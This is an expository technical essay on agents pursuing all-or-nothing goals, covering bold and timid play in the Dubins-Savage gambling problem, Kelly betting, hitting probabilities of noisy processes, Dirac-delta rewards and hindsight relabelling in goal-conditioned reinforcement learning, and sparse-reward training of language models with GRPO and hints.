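For the pointer agent, a threshold makes the value of a latch depend on how the agent groups its purchases. Suppose the agent ignores any chance below one in a million. A latch that works one time in a billion then matters only as a tie-break, and the agent won't pay a cent for it. But the agent might pay a large sum for 2,000 of these latches, because together they have about a two-in-a-million chance of producing a hit. If a hit were worth a fixed finite amount, the agent could multiply that amount by the probability and would not need a threshold.

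Someone who decides that bounded utility is probably right may still end up reckless. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who is unsure which theory of value is true, ranks options by expected utility and respects any judgement on which all the theories agree. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that this person's utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If any theory with positive weight has an unbounded utility function, the sum is unbounded too, and the person becomes reckless. They could avoid this by acting only on the theory they find most likely, but they would then ignore what is at stake according to every other theory.

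## Choosing actions when only reaching the target counts

So far the pointer agent has made single choices, such as between two latches. Many goals instead require a series of actions, each chosen after seeing how the earlier ones turned out. The classic case is a gambling problem that Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage solved in their 1965 book *Inequalities for Stochastic Processes*. A player has $100, needs $200 and values nothing else. The player can bet repeatedly at even money, so a $10 stake either gains or loses $10. Each bet wins with probability p, which is 18/38, or about 0.474, for a bet on red in American roulette.

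*Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability* (Berry, Heath and Sudderth, 1973) uses an all-or-nothing utility function that counts any fortune at or above the target as a success. A player who never stakes more than the amount still needed can't go over $200, so aiming for "exactly $200" and "at least $200" leads to the same choices here.

### Bold play and timid play

Under bold play, the player stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Under timid play, the player stakes $1 every time. Starting with $100, a bold player makes a single bet and reaches the target with probability 0.474.

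We write F(x) for its chance of success from any fortune x, measured as a fraction of the target, so that $50 is 1/4.

- If x is at most 1/2, the player stakes all of it. A win doubles the fortune and a loss ends the game, so F(x) = pF(2x).
- If x is at least 1/2, the player stakes 1 − x. A win reaches the target and a loss leaves 2x − 1, so F(x) = p + (1 − p)F(2x − 1).

F(1/2) = p because F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1. The chance of reaching the target is then p², or 0.224, from $50 and p + (1 − p)p, or 0.723, from $150.

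*How to Gamble If You Must*, by Siegrist, derives the chance that timid play, betting $1 at a time, reaches the target. It is ((q/p)ˣ − 1)/((q/p)ᵃ − 1), where p is the chance of winning each bet, q is 1 − p, x is the starting fortune in dollars and a is the target. In roulette q/p is 10/9, so a player who starts with $100 and needs $200 succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. The player makes about 1,900 bets on average and nearly always loses everything. Betting $10 at a time raises the chance of success to 26 per cent, and betting $50 at a time raises it to 45 per cent.

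### Why the size of the stakes matters

In roulette, each bet loses 1/19 of the stake on average. The player ends with either $200 or nothing, so the average final fortune is 200 times the chance of success. Therefore

200 × (chance of success) = 100 − (average total staked)/19.

The best strategy is the one that stakes the least in total. Getting from $100 to either $0 or $200 takes at least $100 in stakes, and bold play stakes exactly that, so no strategy can do better than 0.474. (Quitting early with some money left never helps a player who values only the target.)

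If p is 0.55, each bet instead gains a tenth of the stake on average, and the equation becomes

200 × (chance of success) = 100 + (average total staked)/10.

The player now wants to stake as much as possible in total before the game ends. Small bets achieve this by making the game last longer. With $1 bets, the game lasts about 1,000 rounds on average and the player fails about twice in a billion attempts, compared with 45 per cent of the time under bold play.

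This argument is enough for a player who starts exactly halfway. For other fortunes, Siegrist gives a more general test. Let V(x) be a strategy's chance of success from fortune x. The strategy is optimal if, for every fortune x and every permitted stake y,

V(x) ≥ pV(x + y) + qV(x − y).

In other words, the player can't gain by making one different bet and then going back to the strategy. If that holds, the average of V can't rise from one bet to the next, whatever the player does. At the end V is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, so no strategy can have a better chance of success than the starting value of V. For example, a roulette player with $100 could stake $50 first and play boldly afterwards. The chance of success would be 0.474 × 0.723 + 0.526 × 0.224, or 0.461, which is lower than the 0.474 from playing boldly from the start. Bold play passes the test in every unfavourable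 game, and timid play passes it in every favourable game with a minimum bet.

Other strategies are sometimes as good as bold play. A bold player with $125 stakes $75, but one who stakes $25 first and then plays boldly has the same 59 per cent chance of reaching the target. Random's *Optimal Strategies*, part of an online probability textbook, constructs infinitely many such alternatives. With exactly $100, however, the only optimal bet is the full amount.

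If a favourable game has no minimum bet, a strategy found by Berry and colleagues reaches the target with probability 1. The same textbook page, written later, is therefore wrong to conclude that no optimal strategy exists because ever smaller constant bets bring the chance of success ever closer to 1. In Berry and colleagues' strategy, the player stakes the square of the current fortune, with both amounts measured as fractions of the target. If the target is $200, a player with $100 stakes $50, but a player with $20 stakes only $2. As the fortune shrinks, the player risks a smaller share of it, and so always recovers eventually. A player who must land on exactly $200 can cap the stake at the amount still needed.

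The player may not need to know whether the game is favourable. Berry and colleagues also describe a strategy that keeps a small reserve and bets almost boldly with the rest. If the player loses everything but the reserve, they go back to staking the square of what remains. Keeping the reserve only slightly lowers the chance of reaching the target in an unfavourable game, and in a favourable one the player can rebuild from it. With a small enough reserve, the chance of success is as close as the player likes to the best possible for every p.

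This works only if the player can divide money as finely as needed. Berry and colleagues computed a case in which all stakes are whole units, the target is 8 and the player has 5. If the player knows p, a stake of 1 is optimal whatever p is. If p is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4, the best stake is 3.

### The value of money on the way to the target

F rises everywhere, so an extra cent always improves the bold player's chances. Yet unless p is 1/2, the slope of F is zero at almost every point. We can see this by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into 2ⁿ equal stretches and labelling each with the first n binary digits of the numbers in it. Across a stretch, F rises by a product of n factors, with a p for each 0 in the label and a q for each 1. Almost every number has about as many 0s as 1s in the long run, so the typical rise is roughly (pq)^(n/2). Dividing by the width of the stretch gives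 a slope of (4pq)^(n/2), which shrinks towards zero as n grows because 4pq is below 1 unless p is 1/2. All of F's rise happens at the numbers without this balance of digits, which have a total length of zero. Siegrist shows that F is the cumulative distribution of a random number with no atoms and no density.

This makes the value of small sums uneven. For a roulette player with $100, losing $1.56 (1/128 of the target) cuts the chance of success by 1.0 percentage points, while gaining $1.56 adds only 0.6 points. If offered a single fair coin toss before the roulette began, the player would therefore refuse to toss for $1.56. The player would accept a toss for $100, which offers a 50 per cent chance of success instead of 47.4 per cent, and would be indifferent to a toss for $50. All three responses follow from the same all-or-nothing utility function.

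### Three agents in the same casino

We can compare the target seeker with two agents that want as much money as possible. One maximises expected money and the other maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth. All three start with $100, and the minimum bet is $1.

| Agent | Roulette, p = 18/38 | Favourable game, p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Target seeker | Stakes everything | Stakes $1 at a time |
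| Expected money | Stakes nothing | Stakes everything, every time |
| Expected log wealth | Stakes nothing | Stakes 10 per cent of its wealth |

Random's *Red and Black* shows that every roulette bet lowers the player's expected fortune, so the money maximiser doesn't bet. The log maximiser doesn't either, because it dislikes variation in its wealth as well as the expected loss. The target seeker bets because keeping $100 is worth nothing to it.

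In the favourable game, the money maximiser takes the most risk. After staking everything for 20 rounds, it has about a six in a million chance of holding $105 million and otherwise has nothing, which gives an average fortune of $673. Ferguson, in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, calls this result "silly" for a player with the odds on their side. Hsieh (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*, points out that the money maximiser stakes as much as it can however slight its advantage. With p = 0.5 + ε, the log maximiser stakes only a fraction 2ε of its wealth.

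The fraction 2p − 1 comes from Kelly (1956), *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. Kelly showed that a player who always stakes this fraction will, with probability 1, eventually overtake and stay ahead of anyone who always stakes a different one. His argument was about long-run growth and didn't assume logarithmic utility, but Ferguson shows that maximising expected log wealth leads to the same stakes.

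The target seeker is therefore the boldest of the three in roulette and the most cautious in the favourable game, but its preferences are the same in both. It ranks lotteries by their chance of yielding $200, which satisfies the four axioms, just as ranking motors by their chance of hitting x\* does. The roulette bet loses $5.26 on average, which is a waste only for an agent that values average money. The target seeker has no reason to make that bet once it has $200, whereas the money maximiser always has a reason to keep betting in the favourable game.

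### Distance and deadlines

How much the target seeker risks also depends on how far it is from the target. In roulette, a gambler using bold play bets $50 when they have $50, $100 when they have $100, and only $10 when they have $190.

A deadline can make the target seeker take large risks even in a favourable game. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, imagine a player who must repay a loan shark within T rounds. The best chance of success with i dollars and T rounds left is

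f(i, T) = max [pf(i + s, T − 1) + (1 − p)f(i − s, T − 1)],

where the maximum is over the permitted stakes s. The calculation starts with no rounds left, when f is 1 at the target and 0 below it, and works backwards. Let p be 0.55 and the target $200. With $100 and one or two rounds left, the player should stake everything, for a 55 per cent chance. With three rounds left, a $50 stake is better and gives a 57.5 per cent chance. With unlimited time, the player should stake $1.

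A player who is merely impatient can compromise between timid and bold play. Ekhad and Zeilberger find that when each bet wins with probability 0.6, timid play takes 500 rounds on average to turn $100 into $200 or lose it. Staking about a tenth of the current fortune takes about 45 rounds and still succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time. Bold play takes one round but succeeds only 60 per cent of the time.

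Biologists have applied the same idea to foraging animals. *Optimal State Equation for the Control of a Diffusion* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2024) analyses a model in which an animal can switch between two kinds of prey and needs its energy to be above a threshold at a fixed time. The animal should hunt the more variable prey when it is below the threshold and the steadier prey when it is above. As a simplified example, suppose both kinds just cover the animal's needs on average, and it must choose one for the rest of the day. The total energy gain has a standard deviation of 2 units with the variable prey and 0.5 with the steady prey. If the animal is one unit short, its chance of ending above the threshold is 31 per cent with the variable prey and 2 per cent with the steady prey. If it is one unit above, the chances are 69 and 98 per cent.

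An investor who wants to reach a given level of wealth by a fixed date faces a similar problem. *Reaching Goals by a Deadline* (Browne, 1997) shows that the best strategy with a single stock is equivalent to buying a digital option. Like the investor's goal, the option is all-or-nothing, paying a fixed sum if the stock ends above a set price and nothing otherwise.

### When bold play fails

Bold play can stop being optimal when the casino limits stakes. Suppose the target is $200, the maximum stake is $60 and the player has $98. Bold play stakes $60. If the player loses, the remaining $38 grows to $76, $136 and $196 with three straight wins, so a fourth win is needed. If the player stakes $58 instead and loses, the remaining $40 reaches $200 in three straight wins, growing to $80, $140 and then $200. When wins are rare enough, needing one fewer win after a loss outweighs any advantage of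 the larger stake, so staking $58 is better.

This example follows an argument of Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg 2018) extends the argument and proves that when the maximum stake is an irrational fraction of the target, bold play is not optimal for any p below 1/2. Wilkins had proved that it remains optimal when the maximum is one third of the target, one quarter, one fifth and so on. Schweinsberg's proof doesn't settle what happens at other rational fractions when p is close to 1/2. A target seeker facing a stake limit should therefore calculate its best bet rather than assume that the largest one is best.

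Even when every bet is unfavourable, bold play can fail if the chance of winning depends on the player's fortune. Suppose a player with $50 wants to reach $200 and wins each bet with probability 0.49, except that the probability is 0.01 when the player has exactly $100. Bold play takes the player to $100 and then $200 with a chance of only 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5 per cent. The player can avoid $100 by staking $49 first, going from $50 to $99, then to $198, and then to $200, with a chance of at least 0.49³, or about 12 per cent. Schweinsberg credits Dubins with showing that bold play can fail this way. For games with whole-number stakes, Dubins (1998), in *Discrete Red-and-Black with Fortune-Dependent Win Probabilities*, proves that timid play remains optimal as long as no win chance is below 1/2.

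### Steering a noisy process

An agent controlling a pointer that moves continuously faces the same question as one placing a series of bets. It can choose among several settings, each of which gives the pointer an average velocity μ towards x\* and random noise that adds variance σ² per second. The agent wants the pointer to reach x\* before it reaches a point where the attempt fails. *Continuous-Time Red and Black* (1985) shows that, under mild conditions, the agent should always choose the setting with the highest μ/σ².

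Bäuerle and Bayraktar (2012), in *A Note on Applications of Stochastic Ordering to Control Problems*, give a short proof.

1. Whether the pointer reaches x\* before the failure point depends on its path but not on how quickly it travels along it.
2. We can therefore speed up or slow down the clock for each setting until the noise is the same for all of them.
3. On the new clock, the average velocity is μ/σ². With equal noise, a process with a higher velocity stays at least as far ahead at every moment, so it has at least as good a chance of reaching x\* first.

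For example, suppose x\* is one centimetre to the pointer's right and the failure point is one centimetre to its left. With one setting, the pointer drifts left at 1 centimetre per second and σ² is 1, so the ratio is −1. With another, it drifts left at 2 centimetres per second and σ² is 10, so the ratio is −0.2. The pointer reaches x\* 12 per cent of the time with the first setting and 40 per cent with the second, even though it drifts away from x\* twice as fast with the second.

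The rule also explains bold and timid play. A bet of size s has mean (2p − 1)s and variance 4pqs², so its ratio of mean to variance is proportional to (2p − 1)/s. This ratio is negative in an unfavourable game, where a larger stake (bold play) raises it towards zero, and positive in a favourable game, where a smaller stake (timid play) raises it.

If the same settings are available everywhere on the rail and there is no deadline, the best setting doesn't depend on the pointer's distance from x\*. Distance matters in the casino because players can't stake more than they have, and in the foraging model because time runs out. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* (1989) shows that an agent with a deadline should choose the setting that maximises both σ and μ/σ², if there is one. In an unfavourable game, large stakes do both. In a favourable game, the two aims conflict because small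 stakes increase μ/σ² but slow the player down. A player in a favourable game who instead wants to minimise the average time to the target should maximise the average growth of log wealth, as the log maximiser does.

### When random motion can hit an exact point

An agent can steer a pointer on a rail to an exact target x\* because a continuously moving pointer must pass through x\* to get from one side of it to the other. But at any fixed moment, the probability that a noisy pointer is exactly at x\* is zero. An all-or-nothing agent should therefore use a brake that engages when the pointer reaches x\* rather than a timer that stops it at noon.

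On an endless rail, a pointer with constant noise is certain to reach x\* eventually if it has no drift or drifts towards x\*. If it starts at a distance d from x\* and drifts away at speed v, a formula in Chen and colleagues implies that it ever reaches x\* with probability e^(−2vd/σ²). For a distance of one centimetre, a drift of 0.1 centimetres per second and a σ² of 1, the probability is 82 per cent.

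On a flat table, the pointer can go around x\*. Suppose it wanders without drift from a distance r, and consider its chance of coming within ε of x\* before it gets as far away as R. Since the motion favours no direction, the chance from any position must equal the average chance over a small circle around that position. The only functions of distance with this property are a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm, so the chance is

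ln(R/r) / ln(R/ε).

With r at one centimetre and R at one metre, the chance is 67 per cent for a tolerance of a millimetre, 33 per cent for a thousandth of a millimetre and 20 per cent for a ten-millionth of a millimetre, roughly the size of an atom. The chance falls slowly as ε shrinks, but its limit is zero. This holds for every R, so the pointer has probability zero of ever hitting x\* exactly. In three dimensions, the chance of ever coming within ε is ε/r, which falls much faster.

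Steering towards x\* doesn't help the pointer reach it exactly if the steering has limited strength and the noise stays constant in every direction. It can make likely events unlikely, but over any finite time it can't give a positive probability to an event that had none. The agent would need steering that grows without limit near x\*, or some way to remove the noise. A groove in the table through x\* would be enough, because it makes the problem one-dimensional again. Otherwise the agent can settle for getting within some distance of x\*. On an endless table, a pointer that wanders without drift eventually does this with probability 1, however small the distance.

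## Turning the goal into a reward for a learning agent

The roulette player could work out the best stake because the odds were known. A learning agent usually has to find out what its actions do by trying them, and reinforcement learning is the standard framework for this. At each step the agent is in some state, such as the pointer's position, and chooses an action, such as a nudge to the left. It then enters a new state and receives a number called the reward. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.98, a reward 50 steps away counts about 0.36 times as much as an immediate one.

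The value function gives the expected return from each state, and the Q-function gives it for each pair of a state and a first action. The best possible Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = reward + γ × (average over next states s′ of the highest Q(s′, a′)).

In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate of Q. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate at the next state.

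### Rewarding near misses

To train such an agent to reach a state, the usual reward is 1 if the agent is within a tolerance ε of that state and 0 otherwise. *Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) uses this reward for mazes and robot control, and *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) uses it for robots that follow written instructions. A common variant gives −1 at every step until the agent succeeds, but in the experiments in *SUN* (2026) this worked worse than a reward of 1 at the goal.

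Discounting slightly changes the goal. Suppose one policy reaches the target with probability 0.9 after 100 steps, another reaches it with probability 0.5 after 10 steps, and the attempt ends when the agent reaches the target. An all-or-nothing agent prefers the first. With γ = 0.98, the first has an expected return of 0.12 and the second 0.41, so the learning agent prefers the second. A designer who cares only about success should keep γ close to 1 or set a fixed time limit without discounting.

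A more serious problem is that the agent earns the reward less often as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the state has n coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and noise spreads the agent roughly evenly over all states. Its chance of being within Euclidean distance ε of the goal is then proportional to εⁿ. For ε = 0.1, the chance is about 3.1 per cent in two dimensions and 1 in 190,000 in six. An agent that takes 200 steps per attempt would land within ε of the goal about six times per attempt in two dimensions, but only about once in a thousand attempts in six dimensions.

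Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, distinguish two ways this can cause problems. If the world is noisy, the value of even the best policy shrinks like εⁿ. If the world is deterministic and some sequence of actions leads exactly to the goal, the best policy keeps its value however small ε is. But an agent that explores at random will hardly ever find that sequence, and until it does, every reward it receives is 0.

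### Taking the tolerance to zero

Blier and Ollivier's solution is to make the reward infinitely sparse and then calculate its effect instead of waiting to observe it. Their agent learns to reach many goals, with a new one drawn at random for each attempt. The derivation has four steps.

1. Divide the tolerance reward by the volume of the ball of radius ε, so that hits become more valuable as they become rarer.
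2. Let ε go to zero. The reward becomes a Dirac delta at the state the agent is in. It is a measure over goals, which assigns 1 to any region of goals that contains the current state and 0 to any other region.
3. Treat values as measures too. The value of an action is then no longer a number for each goal but an amount for each region of goals.
4. Learn the density of that measure, written q(s, a, g), relative to the distribution from which the training goals are drawn.

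For any one goal, ranking actions by density gives the same order as ranking them by the rescaled values, so the agent again ranks its options by their density at the target.

Dividing by the volume isn't enough. On the metre-long rail, with the pointer and the goal placed evenly at random, a tolerance of one millimetre gives a reward of 500 with probability 0.002 (ignoring the ends of the rail). At a thousandth of a millimetre, the reward is 500,000 with probability 0.000002. The average is 1 in both cases, but the variance rises from about 500 to about 500,000. In the limit the reward is 0 with probability 1, so an agent that learns from samples never sees a nonzero reward.

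But we can calculate the average without seeing a hit. Wherever the pointer is, it has reached exactly one goal, its current position. In *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) describe learning to reach arbitrary states as a task "with rewards everywhere". Averaging over all goals turns the spike into a finite term, the credit for the current position. They prove that the resulting update has the same average as the naive one but finite variance, provided the function being learned is smooth and bounded.

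Blier and Ollivier call their version of Q-learning δ-DQN. It is easiest to follow with a table of values instead of a neural network. Suppose the pointer moves among the 101 whole-centimetre marks. After each step from s to s′ by action a, the agent draws a goal g at random and makes two changes, where η is a small learning rate:

- q(s, a, s) rises by η.
- q(s, a, g) changes by η × (γ × highest q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g)).

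The first change credits the agent for the goal it has actually reached. The second passes value back from the new state to the action that led there. If a nudge to the right moves the pointer from mark 39 to mark 40, and the agent draws 40 as the goal, the value of that nudge for reaching 40 moves towards γ times the best value at 40.

The first change only raises values, so the second has to lower them. The first adds η after each step, but the agent draws mark s as its goal only about once in 101 times, so the fall each time it draws s has to be about 101 times as large as η. The two changes balance when q is 101 times the ordinary Q-value, which leaves the order of the actions unchanged.

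### What this means for an agent with one target

The pointer agent's only goal is x\*, but on a continuous rail the pointer never stops exactly there, so the credit always goes to the position it did reach. If the agent kept a separate table entry for every point, it would learn nothing about x\*, however long it trained. It learns about x\* because its neural network gives similar values to similar goals, so credit for stopping at 40.0001 centimetres also raises the value of x\*.

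This need not mean that the agent values near misses, because it can treat them as evidence about where an action tends to leave the pointer. Doing so assumes that the density varies smoothly around x\*. That assumption is reasonable for a motor that scatters the pointer, but it fails for a latch that catches the pointer only at x\*, because stops just beside the latch give no evidence about it.

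Exact control also causes mathematical problems. Blier and colleagues consider a world in which, for every state, some action leads straight to it. Each of infinitely many goals then has a positive value, so the total over all goals is infinite and no ordinary density can represent it. They also show that, with continuous states, the equation for the best values can have more than one solution, although one is always smaller than the rest and is the natural choice.

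### Learning from the goals an agent reached by accident

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes an older method that also learns from missed goals. It gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have been good if the net had been further to the right. After each attempt, the agent stores what happened with the original goal, and then again with a state it reached as the goal. This is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the world responds to them.

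In the simplest test, the state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has to match a target row exactly. The agent could solve the task only up to 13 bits (8,192 possible states) without relabelling, but up to 50 bits (about 10¹⁵ states) with it. The same method trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects to within a fixed distance of a target position. It worked better with the all-or-nothing reward than with rewards that rose as the object got closer.

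Relabelling can mislead the agent when outcomes are partly random. Blier and Ollivier give an example in which they add one action to an ordinary environment. The action sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there for the rest of the attempt. On the rail with 101 marks, this jump reaches mark 40 about 1 per cent of the time. But relabelling treats whichever mark the agent lands on as the goal, so it records every jump as a success.

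Suppose the agent relabels the goal 80 per cent of the time and otherwise keeps the original, as in Blier and Ollivier's experiments. If it jumps equally often whatever its original goal, the records for mark 40 will show the jump succeeding about 80 per cent of the time. They prove that relabelling overestimates the jump in any finite environment with such an action, and in practice their agent learned to choose it every time.

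They also prove that the bias disappears in deterministic worlds if every state can be reached from every other and the agent sometimes tries every action. The bias arises because the relabelled goal depends on what happened after the action. Knowing that the goal was 40 makes it more likely that the jump landed on 40. In a deterministic world, the state and action fix the next state, so the goal adds no information about it. This helps explain why relabelling had worked so well on simulated robots, most of which are deterministic.

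*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) finds a further complication when goals are continuous. If the agent keeps track of both the goal it was pursuing and the goal used to score it, relabelling gives the right value when the two are exactly equal. A relabelled goal has probability zero of matching the original, so only records that were not relabelled affect that case. But relabelled records do affect cases where the two goals are nearly equal, and a neural network can carry their bias over to the case where the goals match. The theorem guarantees the correct value only on a set of measure zero, which is little help with a network that smooths over such sets.

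### The torus and the robot arm

Blier and Ollivier compared the three methods on a torus, a space with n coordinates that each wrap around from 1 to 0. Each action moves the agent a fixed distance along one coordinate, and the environment then adds random noise. The agent has 200 steps, and its score depends on how close it is to the goal at the end. They also compared the methods on two tasks with a simulated robot arm. In FetchReach, the arm has to bring its tip to a point in three-dimensional space, and in FetchPush it has to push a cube to a target. A dash in the table means they reported no result.

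| Task | Tolerance reward | Hindsight relabelling | Dirac reward (δ-DQN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus, 4 dimensions | Learns | Learns fastest | Learns |
| Torus, 6 dimensions | Fails | Learns fastest | Learns |
| Torus, 4 dimensions, with jump and freeze | Learns | Fails | Learns |
| Torus, more than 15 dimensions | – | Learns | Fails |
| FetchReach | Learns | Learns | Learns |
| FetchPush | – | Learns | Fails |

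The Dirac reward did better than the tolerance reward throughout, and it beat relabelling in the environment built to expose relabelling's bias. But these are toy problems, and the Dirac method failed on the harder robot tasks, including one with a simulated hand. On FetchPush, the arm often pushed the cube by accident, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the failure there.

One of the two explanations Blier and Ollivier suggest is that a network has to represent a spike. Suppose an action leaves each coordinate normally distributed around the goal with a standard deviation of 0.05. The density at the goal is then about 64 in two dimensions, 260,000 in six and more than 10¹³ in fifteen, while the average density over the whole torus is 1. The network has to be accurate at both extremes. As a partial remedy, Blier and colleagues had proposed leaving the known spike at the current state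 out of the network and learning only the smooth remainder.

The other explanation is variance. The agent quickly learns the value of being at a goal from the Dirac term, but it still passes that value back by drawing goals at random, and most of them are unrelated to where it is. Schramm and colleagues saw the effect in their own tests, where the estimated value at the states the agent visited kept growing until the agent happened to draw a nearby goal, then crashed to zero and began to grow again.

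Schramm and colleagues' alternative keeps relabelling but corrects for the bias. It estimates how likely each relabelled goal was before and after the action's outcome, and gives less weight to records that look good only in hindsight. For the jump on the rail, a recorded success at mark 40 would get a weight of about 1/101, because that was the jump's chance of producing it. The method also draws some goals independently of the outcome, because relabelled records alone would never include a jump that missed its goal.

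This agent learned the torus task with the freeze action, where plain relabelling again failed and variance hampered the Dirac method. In another test, a robot threw a ball at a target and had a 50 per cent chance of facing wind. The corrected method succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for plain relabelling. It also learned to wait at a red light that the agent using plain relabelling ran. The correction needs about two and a half times as many network evaluations per update, and its proof assumes the agent can see everything relevant about the current state.

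### Successor measures

The successor measure is the idea from this work that has lasted best. For a fixed policy and starting point, it gives the expected discounted time the agent will spend in each region of states. Its total over all states is 1/(1 − γ), or 50 when γ is 0.98. Peter Dayan introduced a version for finitely many states in 1993, and Blier and colleagues extended it to continuous ones. An agent that has learned the measure can calculate the policy's value for any reward by multiplying the reward in each region by the time spent there and adding the results.

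With finitely many states, a reward of 1 at a single state g makes the policy's value equal to the expected discounted time at g. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) builds a contrastive method from this identity. With continuous states, the expected time at exactly g is usually zero, so the density at g takes its place.

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) traces how later methods built on this. It covers agents that train without a reward and must then pursue one they are given without further training. Forward-backward representations, a leading approach, express the density as the product of two learned lists of numbers, F for the current state and action and B for the future state. The training target still includes the Dirac term. To pursue a reward, the agent averages B over the states in its data, weighting each state by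 its reward, and uses the resulting list z to choose actions.

If a single-outcome goal is written as a reward of 1 at x\* and 0 elsewhere, and the data are spread smoothly over the rail, the average in this recipe is zero. Every action then has an estimated value of zero, so the agent is indifferent between them. If the goal is instead written as a Dirac reward at x\*, the average is B(x\*), which gives the agent something to aim for.

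More recent work extends the approach but does not settle how exact a goal should be. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies successor measures to agents that make decisions at more than one level. *BeJEPA* (2026) controls a simulated humanoid using a quantity related to the successor measure, but its reward is the similarity between the current state and the goal, so near misses earn partial credit. *Shift Before You Learn* (2025) tests successor measures in a maze with 104 separate states, where the agent has a positive probability of reaching the exact goal. It reports how often the agent reaches that goal and how often it reaches the goal's immediate neighbourhood.

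*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of tests for goal-reaching agents, defines its official objective with a Dirac delta at the goal. Park and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the formula is not strictly well defined for continuous states. In practice, each task has its own criterion for success. They also say that handling randomness properly remains an open problem, because many methods assume a deterministic world and are too optimistic in a noisy one.

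### Relabelling since 2025

Despite its bias, relabelling is still the standard method. *SUN* uses it because an untrained agent almost never reaches the goal it was given. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to robots that follow written instructions. When a robot fails at a task, the method looks for a task that the attempt did accomplish and trains the robot on that one.

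*Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes a new form of this bias in robots that can fail permanently, for example by falling over. If training uses only the states before the failure as relabelled goals, the agent overestimates its chance of reaching them. The error is largest for attempts that end soonest, so the most dangerous behaviour can look best.

In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing which goals to use for relabelling by training a network that outputs a value for every goal at once and updating all the values from each step of experience. With 512 goals, this slowed training by only 34 per cent compared with learning about one goal at a time, while relabelling every record with every goal was 264 times slower than their method. It should also remove the bias that favours the jump, since each outcome counts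 as a failure for every goal it missed. However, the network has to divide its capacity among all the goals, and it did worse on some easy ones until Matthews and colleagues paired it with a second network that handles only the current goal.

The method needs a finite list of goals. For their main test, Matthews and colleagues used conditions that many states can satisfy, such as standing next to a tree or having five pieces of wood. They didn't use exact states because the test takes place in Craftax, a game that generates a new world for each attempt. The agent never sees the same state twice, so an exact state would be a meaningless target.

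## Training when success is rare or only the best attempt counts

Relabelling works because an attempt that misses one goal reaches another. A wrong answer to a maths problem usually can't be reused this way, so a language model that learns only from whether its answers are right has to get some right by chance before it can improve.

### Groups that teach nothing

AI developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each problem G times and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

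advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9 and each wrong attempt's is −0.26. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

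A useful group therefore needs at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

a formula that Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, use to measure how much signal a problem provides. With G = 16, a mixed group is almost certain when p is 1/2. When p is 0.001, the chance is 1.6 per cent, so only about one group in 63 teaches the model anything.

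Larger groups don't solve this. When p is small, the chance of a mixed group is about G × p, so it rises only in proportion to group size. Groups of 64 are mixed 6.2 per cent of the time, but each takes four times as many attempts as a group of 16. Either way, the model needs about a thousand attempts for each useful group. If p is exactly zero, as it is for a motor that scatters the pointer smoothly around x\*, no number of attempts is enough.

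*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a training run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The model could not do the task at all, so every attempt in every group was wrong. Verma fixed this by starting with an easier task and then raising the difficulty, without changing the algorithm.

A reward of zero can have other causes. In another of Verma's runs, a limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) cut off every answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model came close to the maximum reward. In a third run, on competition maths, 70 per cent of the steps had zero reward and Verma nearly stopped the training, but the model was learning steadily from the other steps. The share of mixed groups is therefore more useful than the average reward for judging whether the model can still learn.

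Partial credit for something easier, such as writing the answer in the required format, can create a signal, but Verma warns that the model may then perfect the format while its accuracy stays at zero. Verma suggests rewarding the format only when the answer is correct. That removes the incentive to produce well-formatted wrong answers, but every wrong answer then scores zero again, so the early signal is lost too. The same tradeoff applies to single-outcome goals, because credit for anything short of the target can help an agent get started but also gives it something else to pursue.

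### Hints and curricula

A hint makes a problem easier during training without changing what counts as a correct answer. Xia and colleagues use a second language model to write the hints. When the model being trained fails all eight attempts at a problem, the second model receives the problem, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The model being trained then makes eight new attempts with each hint and trains on the eight made with the most useful hint. It gets no hints during testing.

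A hint can also give too much away. If it does the hardest step, the model may learn to use hints instead of learning to solve the problem. Xia and colleagues therefore measure how far correct answers rely on the hint. For each correct answer, they take the logarithm of how many times more probable the hint makes it. The average of these logarithms is the reliance, ρ. They prove that

(success rate without the hint) ≥ (success rate with the hint) × e^(−ρ).

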